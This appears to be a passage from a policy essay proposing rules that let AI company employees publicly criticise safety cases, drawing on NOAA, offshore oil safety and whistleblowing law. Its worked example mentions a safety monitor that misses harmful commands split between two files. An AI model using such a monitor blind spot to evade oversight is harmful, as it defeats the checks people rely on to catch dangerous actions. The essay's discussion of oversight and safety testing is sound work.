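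NOAA's acting chief scientist opened an investigation under the integrity policy, and the agency brought in the independent National Academy of Public Administration. In 2020 the academy's panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and a senior communications official had broken the policy, partly by not letting the Birmingham office contribute to a statement about its own forecast.

The forecasters could correct the president's mistake without waiting for approval, which mattered because people were deciding whether to evacuate. They kept their jobs, and outsiders publicly established that their leaders had behaved badly. No AI developer has a comparable process for investigating its own executives and publishing the result. But the finding had few visible consequences for Jacobs, who returned to lead NOAA in 2025 after Trump nominated him and the Senate confirmed him. In July 2025,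 the agency put on leave two officials who had helped run the investigation, but said the reasons were unrelated.

#### How often officials interfere

Surveys suggest that interference is common enough to matter, but most have low response rates. In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Government Accountability Project, two advocacy groups, reported on a survey they had sent to about 1,600 federal climate scientists. Of the 279 who replied, about 150 said they had experienced at least one incident of political interference in the previous five years. People with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. But even if none of the scientists who didn't reply had experienced interference, those 150 would be about 9% of everyone who received the survey.

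In 2018, the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a larger survey to more than 63,000 experts at 16 agencies, and about 7% answered. Nearly a fifth of respondents said someone had asked them to omit the phrase "climate change" from their work. A slightly larger share said they had avoided the subject or the phrase without being told to, which is a chilling effect.

A 2018 survey of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff by the agency's inspector general had a higher response rate, about 24%. Among respondents who felt able to judge, 56% were satisfied with how the EPA carried out its scientific integrity policy, but 59% were dissatisfied with the agency's culture of scientific integrity. Many employees evidently thought managers could follow the policy and still discourage people from speaking.

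#### Whether the policies still apply

In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It told agencies to write new scientific integrity policies and, until they did, to use the ones in place on January 19, 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office. NOAA scientists already had their basic freedoms by that 2021 date, so the order did not remove them at once. However, the order prevails where an older policy conflicts with it, and a senior political appointee at each agency oversees alleged violations of it. It is uncertain how much of NOAA's earlier wording still applies in late 2026, so a scientist would be unwise to rely on the 2011 text when giving an interview without checking it first.

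Scientists who criticise their agency's leaders have less protection than those who discuss their research. In the summer of 2025, EPA employees signed a public letter accusing the agency of ignoring science and undermining its own mission. The EPA, which has had a scientific integrity policy since 2012, put about 140 signatories on leave, accused them of unlawfully undermining the administration's agenda, and later dismissed some of them. The letter mixed scientific complaints with political ones, which made it easier for the agency to treat the signatories as disobedient staff. A critic at an AI developer would be safer commenting on a specific claim in a safety case than on whether the company's leaders deserve trust, though the public may want to hear about both.

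### How the two compare with the proposal

| | British oil platform | NOAA | AI developer under Kokotajlo's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the document? | Workers' representatives and the regulator, but not normally the public | Anyone, once the research is published | Anyone, apart from redacted parts |
| Who may object? | Elected representatives, on behalf of all workers including contractors | The agency's scientists | The company's employees |
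| Where? | In consultations and safety committees, or to an inspector | In interviews, talks and publications | In public |
| Who must answer? | The regulator must accept or reject the safety case; nobody owes the workers a written reply | Nobody, unless someone alleges a breach of the policy | Nobody, though the company would welcome comments |
| What protects the critic? | A statute | An agency policy, along with general protections for federal employees | The company's promise |

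Kokotajlo's proposal would give an AI employee a larger audience than an offshore worker has, and a more detailed document to criticise than a NOAA scientist usually gets. Her protection would be weaker than either of theirs, because a company can withdraw a promise faster than Parliament can repeal a statute. NOAA's experience suggests that even a government policy depends heavily on the people who enforce it.

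The proposal also has no equivalent of the offshore regulator. When a platform's safety representative tells an inspector that the lifeboats are in the wrong place, the inspector can refuse to accept the safety case until the company moves them. But the AI company may still release its model after the engineer posts that the hacking exercises were too short, even if readers agree with her. Publicity can put pressure on a company, but customers and investors may not care about the same faults as a safety regulator.

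Offshore representatives also get training and paid time for the job, yet many had only a few hours to read their safety case. An AI engineer with permission to criticise a 200-page document but no paid time to read it would have to do so in the evenings, probably in the same week her team was trying to release the model.

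## How to write a policy that permits unvetted criticism

No developer, regulator or campaign group seems to have published a complete policy for unvetted criticism. Kokotajlo's proposal for the AI Futures Project covers employees' posts in one sentence and gives no rule for keeping secrets out of them. Ganz and Koch's *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) offers a detailed guide to best practice, but the guide is for legislators and mostly covers reports to employers and authorities. The policy outlined here therefore combines their recommendations with the 2024 open letter and the experience of other industries. Suggestions without a named source are new, and nobody has tested the parts together.

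The company could state its main promise in a few sentences:

> You may publicly criticise anything we publish about the safety of our systems or practices. You don't need to ask us or tell us first. Do not reveal anything on the list below, and make clear that you are not speaking for the company. We will not punish you for your criticism, and you can enforce this promise in court.

### Which documents and which people

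A policy that covered only the safety case would let a company avoid criticism by moving a doubtful claim into a blog post or an executive's testimony. A better policy would cover everything the company publishes to persuade outsiders that its systems or practices are safe. Staff should also be free to point out that the company hasn't published a document it promised. Extending the policy to prices or office politics would add little to safety and give companies more reasons to reject it.

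The company also has to decide how to treat opinions that rest on confidential knowledge, such as the sandbox engineer's "I would not rely on it". Forbidding these opinions because they hint at confidential facts would give the employees who know the most the least freedom to speak. The policy should treat such a statement as an opinion as long as it doesn't disclose the confidential fact behind it.

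Ganz and Koch would have the law protect contractors, consultants, former employees, job applicants, directors, and outside evaluators and their staff, as well as people who help a whistleblower and people the employer suspects of being one. A company can copy most of this list, but it should also say what counts as retaliation against each group. It may retaliate by not renewing a contractor's contract, denying an outside tester access to the next model, or excluding a former employee from a share sale. A ban on "dismissal or demotion" would not cover any of these. Policies can easily leave their coverage unclear. When Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in 2025, AIWI could not tell exactly how far it covered research partners and the extended workforce.

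Ganz and Koch also want to protect "duty speech", the concerns people raise as part of their normal work. Otherwise an employer can argue that a tester who reported a failed test was only doing her job, not whistleblowing. A policy on public criticism needs the same rule, because the people paid to look for faults in a system are often its best-informed critics. The rule needs to exclude only executives and official spokespeople, and only when they are speaking for the company.

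### What critics may not reveal

Most confidentiality agreements forbid employees to reveal anything non-public unless an exception applies. A policy for critics should do the reverse and let them say anything about the covered documents that is not on a short, closed list. Managers could not add to the list after someone had spoken. It might contain:

- information that would help another organisation copy the company's systems, such as model weights, code, architecture and training methods;
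- details that would help someone get past a safeguard or misuse a model, until the company has fixed the weakness;
- personal information about colleagues or users, and what colleagues said in private;
- information that the company must keep secret under a law or a contract with someone else, such as a customer's data or unreleased financial results;
- other unpublished facts about how the company tested or protected a system, but only until a deadline passes.

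The ban on helping others copy a system follows Saunders's definition of a trade secret. Companies will be tempted to interpret the ban too broadly, so the policy could borrow a rule from Britain's offshore regulations, under which a company could not withhold information just because of what it revealed about safety. The exception for contracts also needs a limit, or a developer could hide a bad test result by signing a secrecy agreement with the firm that ran the test.

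The hardest choice is whether to let employees disclose unpublished facts that are not trade secrets, such as a disappointing test result. The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted staff to be free to raise these in public, while Kokotajlo's later proposal doesn't cover them. A temporary ban on disclosing them is a compromise. It gives the company time to publish the fact itself, or to correct an employee who has misread a result, but doesn't let the company keep the fact secret forever.

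The list would apply only to public statements. The policy should state that it does not restrict reports to regulators, law enforcement or legislators.

### An optional check before posting

Some employees will want a second opinion before they post, as Hatfield-Dodds did at Anthropic. A company can offer one without bringing back prior approval if it follows a few rules:

- Employees can post without using the check.
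- The reviewer replies within one working day.
- The reviewer can only point to words that reveal something on the list and say which item they reveal. Opinions, tone and timing are none of the reviewer's business.
- The reviewer works in security, not communications, and does not show the draft to the author's managers.
- The employee can ignore the advice, but the company has to stand by it. If the reviewer clears a post, the company can't later punish the author for leaking.

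The company's promise to stand by the reviewer's advice gives cautious employees a good reason to use the check. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the employee can post anyway, and the company should treat any slip as an honest mistake. A missed deadline would not excuse deliberately publishing model weights.

An optional check can become compulsory in practice once managers start asking, "Did you run that past security?" The company could make this less likely by keeping no list of who has used the check. Instead, the reviewer would give the author a dated receipt, much as NASA does with pilots' reports, and the author would show it only if accused of leaking.

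An employee's disclaimer can be a single sentence, such as "I test models at this company, and these are my own views." Mentioning her area of work helps readers judge how much she is likely to know. On social media, a line in her profile should be enough.

### When the company doesn't answer

The temporary ban on unpublished facts needs a deadline. Saunders imagines a company that gives itself 30 days to say how it will address a concern. In his example, an employee who hears nothing by then talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as possible. The 30-day limit is only an illustration, but it seems reasonable for a concern about a model already in use. It is too long if the company plans to release a model next week, so the company should answer within 30 days or by two working days before the release, whichever is sooner. If an employee raises a concern on the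 afternoon before the release, the company could go ahead but would have to answer her within a week.

The policy should also require any reply to an employee's concern to give the facts on which both sides agree, the decision and the reasons for it, as NASA's formal dissent procedure does. Otherwise the company could meet the deadline by replying only, "We have considered your concern."

If the company doesn't give a proper answer in time, the employee could take her concern to an outside expert body, which would have two weeks to check what she wants to publish. The body could make her remove details that would help an attacker or a competitor, or that belong to another protected category, so she wouldn't have to judge alone what an attacker might find useful. It could not block publication on the grounds that the concern was unimportant, since that power would just move prior approval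 to another organisation.

Ganz and Koch seem to have had mixed feelings about legal protection for public disclosure. In the PDF of their guide, they call it unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend it. On the web page, they write that an excellent bill would include it, at least for imminent and material danger to public health and safety. A company doesn't need a precedent to promise not to enforce its own confidentiality agreements in these cases.

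Saunders would also protect employees who criticise the reporting process or say publicly that it has failed. Otherwise a company could run a useless process and punish anyone who said so.

### Protections that make the promise credible

#### Equity

The contract should say that the company cannot cancel vested equity, reduce it, or buy it back cheaply because the holder criticized the company. It must also say that when the company lets other holders of the same kind of shares sell, the critic can sell on the same terms, and that an outside administrator applies this rule.

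Unvested equity may matter more to a current employee. At the pay Ganz and Koch cite for the median Anthropic engineer, equity is worth about $245,000 to $317,000 a year. An engineer dismissed with three years of equity left to vest would lose roughly $735,000 to $950,000, even if she kept all the equity that had already vested. A company that wants to be believed should therefore let a critic's equity keep vesting for a set period if it dismisses her without good reason.

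Ganz and Koch want the law to let whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily if they lose a work visa. A company can't grant that, but it can keep a sponsored employee on the payroll until it has settled any dispute about her criticism.

#### Rights that employees can enforce

American employers often state in their handbooks that the handbook is not a contract. AIWI wants whistleblowing policies to state clearly that they create individually enforceable rights, and who holds those rights. The simplest way to make a promise to permit unvetted criticism enforceable is to put it in the employment contract, with access to a court instead of arbitration. The company should give a year's notice before weakening the policy, and the old terms should still protect anything people said while those terms were in force.

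The contract could also copy the burden of proof from modern whistleblower statutes. Ganz and Koch would add a rule from California's SB 497, which treats punishment within 90 days of certain protected complaints as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. Many companies decide pay and promotions only once or twice a year, so a 12-month window would suit those decisions better.

An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might post a criticism to gain this protection. The protection should delay her dismissal but not prevent it, because the company could produce performance reviews from before the post. A company without such records would have more trouble dismissing her, which might encourage managers to write honest reviews.

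#### Review before a critic is dismissed

Normally, a company that resents a critic can itself investigate her and decide whether she broke a rule. Under this policy, the company would have to give an employee its reasons and evidence in writing before dismissing her, if she had criticised it in the past year. Forlini reports that Korbak says he received no written reasons.

An outside reviewer would then hear both sides and ask:

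- Did a written rule cover what she did, and could she reasonably have known about it?
- Did she break it?
- What did the company do to people who broke the same rule but had never criticised it?

Only the company has the records that would answer the question about equal treatment, but a reviewer could look at them without publishing them.

The company can't wait weeks to stop an employee from copying model weights. It could suspend her access at once while keeping her on full pay, and the reviewer would have 15 working days to finish. The reviewer's finding might not bind the company, since few companies would let an outsider decide whom they employ. But a company that dismissed a critic against that finding would have to let her equity vest for another year, and she could publish the finding.

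*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) compares the kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety policy. Law firms are good at interviews and investigations but know little about frontier AI, while firms that evaluate AI models have the opposite strengths. One solution is to combine them. In a dismissal case, a law firm could establish the facts and ask a technical adviser whether the information was really sensitive. However, METR could not have advised on Korbak's case because it was a witness.

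Homewood and colleagues also warn that auditors may judge large clients too kindly because they want to keep them. A reviewer who was chosen with the help of staff and served a single fixed term would have less reason to please the company.

#### An outside expert body

The 2024 letter asked for a "verifiably" anonymous route, meaning one whose anonymity employees can check themselves. To make this possible, the outside body would have to run the channel on its own computers, publish the software and accept messages sent from people's homes. AIWI already runs a service called Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. A developer could go further by naming a similar body in its confidentiality agreements that staff may give confidential information to.

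Good software won't protect an employee if only four people could have known what she reported. The body could reduce this risk by sending the company a dozen questions every month, whether or not anyone has complained. The company then couldn't tell from a question about the length of the hacking exercises that somebody had raised the issue.

In Saunders's model, a report goes simultaneously to every director, any relevant regulator, and a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. This makes it hard for one embarrassed recipient to suppress the report, but it also means confidential information is held in more places from which it could leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The government body should therefore see a summary first and ask for technical details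 only when it can't judge the concern without them. Saunders also describes how an employee could misuse the system by submitting intellectual property unrelated to any concern in the hope that it will leak. The body should delete such material.

#### A lawyer

Employees need to be able to show relevant documents to their own lawyer before they know whether anyone has broken the law. Federal trade-secret law protects them when they suspect a violation, but many AI dangers are legal, so the confidentiality agreement should allow these disclosures in every case. The company could also pay into a legal fund managed by someone else, so that it doesn't find out who has asked for help. Ganz and Koch mention that AIWI already directs insiders to lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers grants for the insiders' defence.

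### Rules for work with outside researchers

Safety staff often have to share information with outsiders, which makes it hard to know what counts as a leak. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) points out that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni two days after its president signed a White House accord in late September. Under the accord, companies would work with an independent outside evaluator. Koch and his co-writers conclude that under voluntary rules, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest.

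OpenAI may still have been right about what the three did, because a promise to cooperate with an evaluator doesn't allow every employee to tell the evaluator everything. But a company that makes that promise should tell its staff what they can and can't share.

The company could write a one-page agreement for each project before the work starts. It would list the people who may talk to the outside organisation, the kinds of information they can share without asking, and the kinds that need permission. It would also name someone who answers questions within a day. Any change to the rules would apply only to later conversations, and the company could not fire anyone for something the agreement had allowed.

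Homewood and colleagues recommend keeping a record of which files reviewers read, mainly to protect the company's secrets. The record would also protect staff who work with the reviewers. If managers accused an employee of sharing too much, everyone could check what she had shared instead of arguing from memory.

These agreements would not suit informal contact, such as a conversation at a conference. In those cases, staff would have to rely on the list that applies to public posts.

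### Printing objections in the safety case

An employee can post criticism of a safety case only after the company has published it, and by then the model may already be in use. Employees might have more influence if they could object to a draft and the company had to publish their objections beside its answers, as appeals courts publish dissenting opinions.

Everyone who had worked on the system would receive the draft at least ten working days before publication, with paid time to read it. Each could submit an objection of up to 500 words. The company would have to accept each objection and change the document, reject it with reasons, or promise a further test by a stated date. The company could remove only what was on the list, and the outside body would check the removals.

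The company should also print how many people received the draft and how many objected. A lack of objections could reassure readers somewhat if 150 people had time to read the draft, especially if an anonymous survey showed that staff felt free to speak. It would mean very little if only five people received the draft and they had one afternoon to read it.

Staff could sign their objections or stay anonymous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a hypothetical government project, suggests letting a surrogate represent a dissenter. At an AI company, the surrogate could answer the company's questions about the objection and rewrite it to disguise the author's style. The outside body could confirm that the author had worked on the system. Readers would still trust an anonymous objection a little less, since they couldn't look up the author's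 record.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement and channels that try to resolve it. She prefers the second kind for technical disputes and would use a three-person panel from outside the dissenter's chain of command, with a right of appeal. A developer probably can't convene a panel for every objection, but it could convene one when the dissenter claims that the release should not go ahead, and print and answer other objections without one.

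Choosing which objections to print would save readers' time, but it would also let the company leave out the damaging ones. It's safer to print them all in an appendix and answer similar ones together. The company's lawyers will dislike this, and some employees will write for an audience instead of trying to fix the problem. But the company would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned it.

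OpenAI already requires a dissenting report on each safety case for training and makes the team answer it, so it could start with little extra work by publishing the report and the answer. But an assigned critic is a weaker safeguard than an employee who is worried, because someone told to find faults can choose convenient ones.

### A six-sentence post

Suppose the developer in the earlier example publishes its safety case for the overnight coding model. The document mentions the two-hour limit on the hacking exercises, the model's twelve-hour runs and the monitoring program's score of 97 out of 100. The engineer drafts a post of six sentences:

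1. "I would not let this model run overnight on the evidence in this safety case." She can post this. It is her opinion, and the optional check can't touch it, even if readers guess that she knows more than she is saying.

2. "The hacking exercises stopped after two hours, but the model will run for twelve." She can post this too, ideally with a link to the page, because both figures are public. If the company had redacted the two-hour limit, she would have to treat it as an unpublished fact.

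3. "When we gave it eight hours last month, it solved 11 of the 40 exercises instead of 3." She can't post this yet. She should send it through the internal channel, which starts the 30-day clock. The result may have an innocent explanation, such as an easier set of exercises, and the company should have a chance to publish it or explain it. In the meantime she can write that the company should test the model for as long as it will run, which reveals nothing. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the omission makes the safety case materially misleading about catastrophic risk, she can also tell California's Attorney General at once. Under the rule that the 2024 signatories wanted, she could probably post the result immediately.

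4. "It does better on long tasks because a second network rewrites its notes every few minutes." She should delete this. It would help a competitor copy the model, and her argument doesn't need it. If the company has advertised how well the model handles long tasks, she can quote the advertisement.

5. "The monitor misses any harmful command that the model splits between two files." She should send this to the security team immediately, and to the outside body if nobody fixes it. Posting it would tell an attacker what to do. She can write instead that the monitor missed 3 of the 100 harmful actions that staff planted, since anyone can work that out from the published score. Once the company has fixed the weakness, she can describe it.

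6. "The head of testing cut the exercises short because he cares more about his bonus than about safety." She should delete this, because she is guessing at a colleague's motives. Saunders similarly gives the example of an employee who uses an open-criticism policy to complain about her manager, in comments unrelated to the systems she works on, as a misuse of the policy. The engineer can ask in public why the exercises stopped after two hours. If she has evidence that someone shortened them for money, she should report it as misconduct.

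She might then post this:

> I test models at this company, and these are my own views. Based on the evidence in this safety case, I would not let this model run overnight. The hacking exercises stopped after two hours, but the model will run for twelve. The monitor missed 3 of the 100 harmful actions that staff planted. The company should explain the two-hour limit and test the model for as long as it will run.

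The temporary ban has kept the eight-hour result, the most important fact in the draft, out of the post. Readers may have to wait a month for this evidence, which is a real drawback, but they can already see what is missing from the safety case and ask the company about it.

### How the policy can fail

A company could adopt all of this and still have a frightened workforce. The table lists the likeliest failures and ways to detect them.

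| Failure | What it looks like | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Informal reprisal | Critics get duller projects, worse reviews and fewer invitations | Promotion and departure rates of critics and of similar colleagues; anonymous surveys |
| Over-classification | Reviewers call embarrassing facts secret | Share of the reviewers' warnings that an outsider later judges mistaken |
| Staged openness | Public comments are mostly praise or quibbles | Gap between what staff say anonymously and what they say in public |
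| Empty answers | Replies come late or avoid the point | Time to reply, including the slowest cases; share of criticisms that changed the safety case |
| Careless disclosure | Posts reveal something on the list | Number and seriousness of such disclosures |

Informal reprisal is hard to detect because few people will criticise their employer in any one year. Suppose 15% of staff normally leave each year, and 4 of 12 critics do. That is more than double the usual rate, but if critics were no more likely to leave than other staff, 4 or more of the 12 would still leave about 9% of the time. With 60 critics, the chance of 20 or more leaving would be about 1 in 3,000. A single developer might need several years to reach such numbers, so companies would do better to pool their figures through the outside body. Even a clear difference would not prove retaliation, because people who think their employer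 is reckless have their own reasons to leave. Promotion rates among the critics who stay are a useful second check.

Surveys can give an earlier warning, as they did at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An outsider should run them and look at small teams separately, without publishing results that could identify anyone. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees hold back from outside reviewers:

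- fear of retaliation from managers or colleagues;
- a belief that nothing will change;
- high pay that they don't want to lose;
- worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement.

A survey should ask about each reason employees might keep quiet, because the remedies differ. Stronger protection against dismissal won't help someone who keeps quiet because the company ignored her last three comments.

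Surveys can also reveal staged openness. If 60 of 200 employees say anonymously that they see a serious flaw in a safety case, but only one says so in public, something is keeping the others from speaking publicly. They may just be busy, so the survey should include a question about their reasons.

Over-classification can happen without bad intentions, because nobody gets into trouble for calling something secret. The line about AGI that OpenAI held against Aschenbrenner may be an example, since according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* it matched his team's official public mission. Every few months, an outsider could check a sample of the reviewers' warnings against the list. If a third were mistaken, the reviewers would need retraining or replacing.

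There is no ideal share of criticisms that change the safety case. If none of 40 criticisms changed it, the company is probably not listening, but if nearly all did, employees may be raising only points they know the company will accept. A company could also inflate the share by counting corrected typos as changes, so an outsider should decide which changes were substantial.

AIWI points out that a low number of reports is not necessarily good news. It suggests also tracking appeals, complaints of retaliation and the share of reports that are anonymous. If that share fell while the total stayed about the same, employees would probably be growing less afraid.

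The company should consider how much harm careless disclosures do as well as how many there are. Ten posts that reveal the date of an internal meeting do less harm than one that explains how to get past a safeguard. The company should also compare these disclosures with the leaks it had before the policy, since some employees may have gone to reporters because they had no permitted way to speak. If most of the serious disclosures came from people who had skipped the optional check, the company could make the check faster or easier to trust before deciding to make it compulsory.
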